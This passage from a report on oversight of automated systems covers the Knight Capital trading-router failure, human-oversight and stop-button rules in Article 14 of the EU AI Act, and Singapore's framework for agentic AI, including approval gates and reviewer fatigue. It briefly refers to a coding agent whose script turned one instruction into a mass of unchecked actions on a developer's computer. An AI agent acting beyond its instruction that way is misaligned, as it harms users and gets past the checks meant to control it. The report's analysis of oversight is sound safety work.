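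Knight used an automated router that divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In late July it installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so flagged orders that reached the missed server activated it.

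Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. With the counter moved, the function would no longer stop once an order was filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes, and the eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

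The SEC found fault with nearly every layer of Knight's controls:

- **No adequate check just before the market.** Knight had checks on orders before they reached the router. It had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that went in, and no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved.
- **A limit that nothing enforced.** The excess trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to any control that could stop new orders.
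- **Monitoring that relied on people.** Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. But the monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy.
- **Warnings that nobody acted on.** Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
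- **No guidance on when to disconnect.** Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. If those positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. Knight already had an automatic stop for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build one.

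Like the agent's script on the developer's computer, the router turned an ordinary instruction into a huge number of actions, and a check on the instruction couldn't detect that. A limit has to apply to those actions, just before they reach the market or the disk.

Knight's attempted fix is also a good reason to disconnect first and diagnose afterward. A tired engineer will be tempted to try one more repair during an incident, so the company should decide in advance what level of loss or activity triggers the stop.

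The precedent is limited because a trading firm can add up its orders in dollars, while an agent's file edits, emails and database changes have no common unit. The rule also didn't prevent Knight's loss. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that the firm complied, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

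### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes the ability to interrupt a legal requirement, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent doesn't become high-risk merely because it can delete files. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

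- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article doesn't say how quickly the stop must work, and it has no general requirement for approval before irreversible actions. A developer could therefore supply a working stop button for an agent whose worst mistakes take nine seconds. It would be hard to argue that a person can "effectively" oversee such a system, and the article does require oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. But that is an interpretation, and companies would benefit from a more specific rule.

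The provision on automation bias is also modest, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of security problems with agents were no more careful about approvals than those who hadn't.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The organization using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though a wrong identification in these areas can do some of the most harm.

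The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The whole Act was originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

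### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's framework deals with agents directly. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and revised it in May and June. Its recommendations to organizations are not binding.

IMDA's framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends approval for other high-stakes actions and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the typical length. It makes more sense to treat the examples of irreversible actions as a starting point than to apply them literally. Requiring approval for all communications would include every routine delivery notice, and IMDA also warns about fatigue and says that people can't continuously oversee everything agents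 do at scale.

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, these figures can point to a problem but can't confirm one. In its framework, IMDA also prefers access controls to written instructions, asks organizations to plan how to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and recommends blocking an action by default if the approver can't be reached or no approval policy covers it.

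In one of its case studies, the company Dayos sorts support tickets by severity and by how far it can reverse the agent's work. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems. An audit every two weeks can be enough for work that Dayos can still correct by then, but it would come far too late to stop a bad release.
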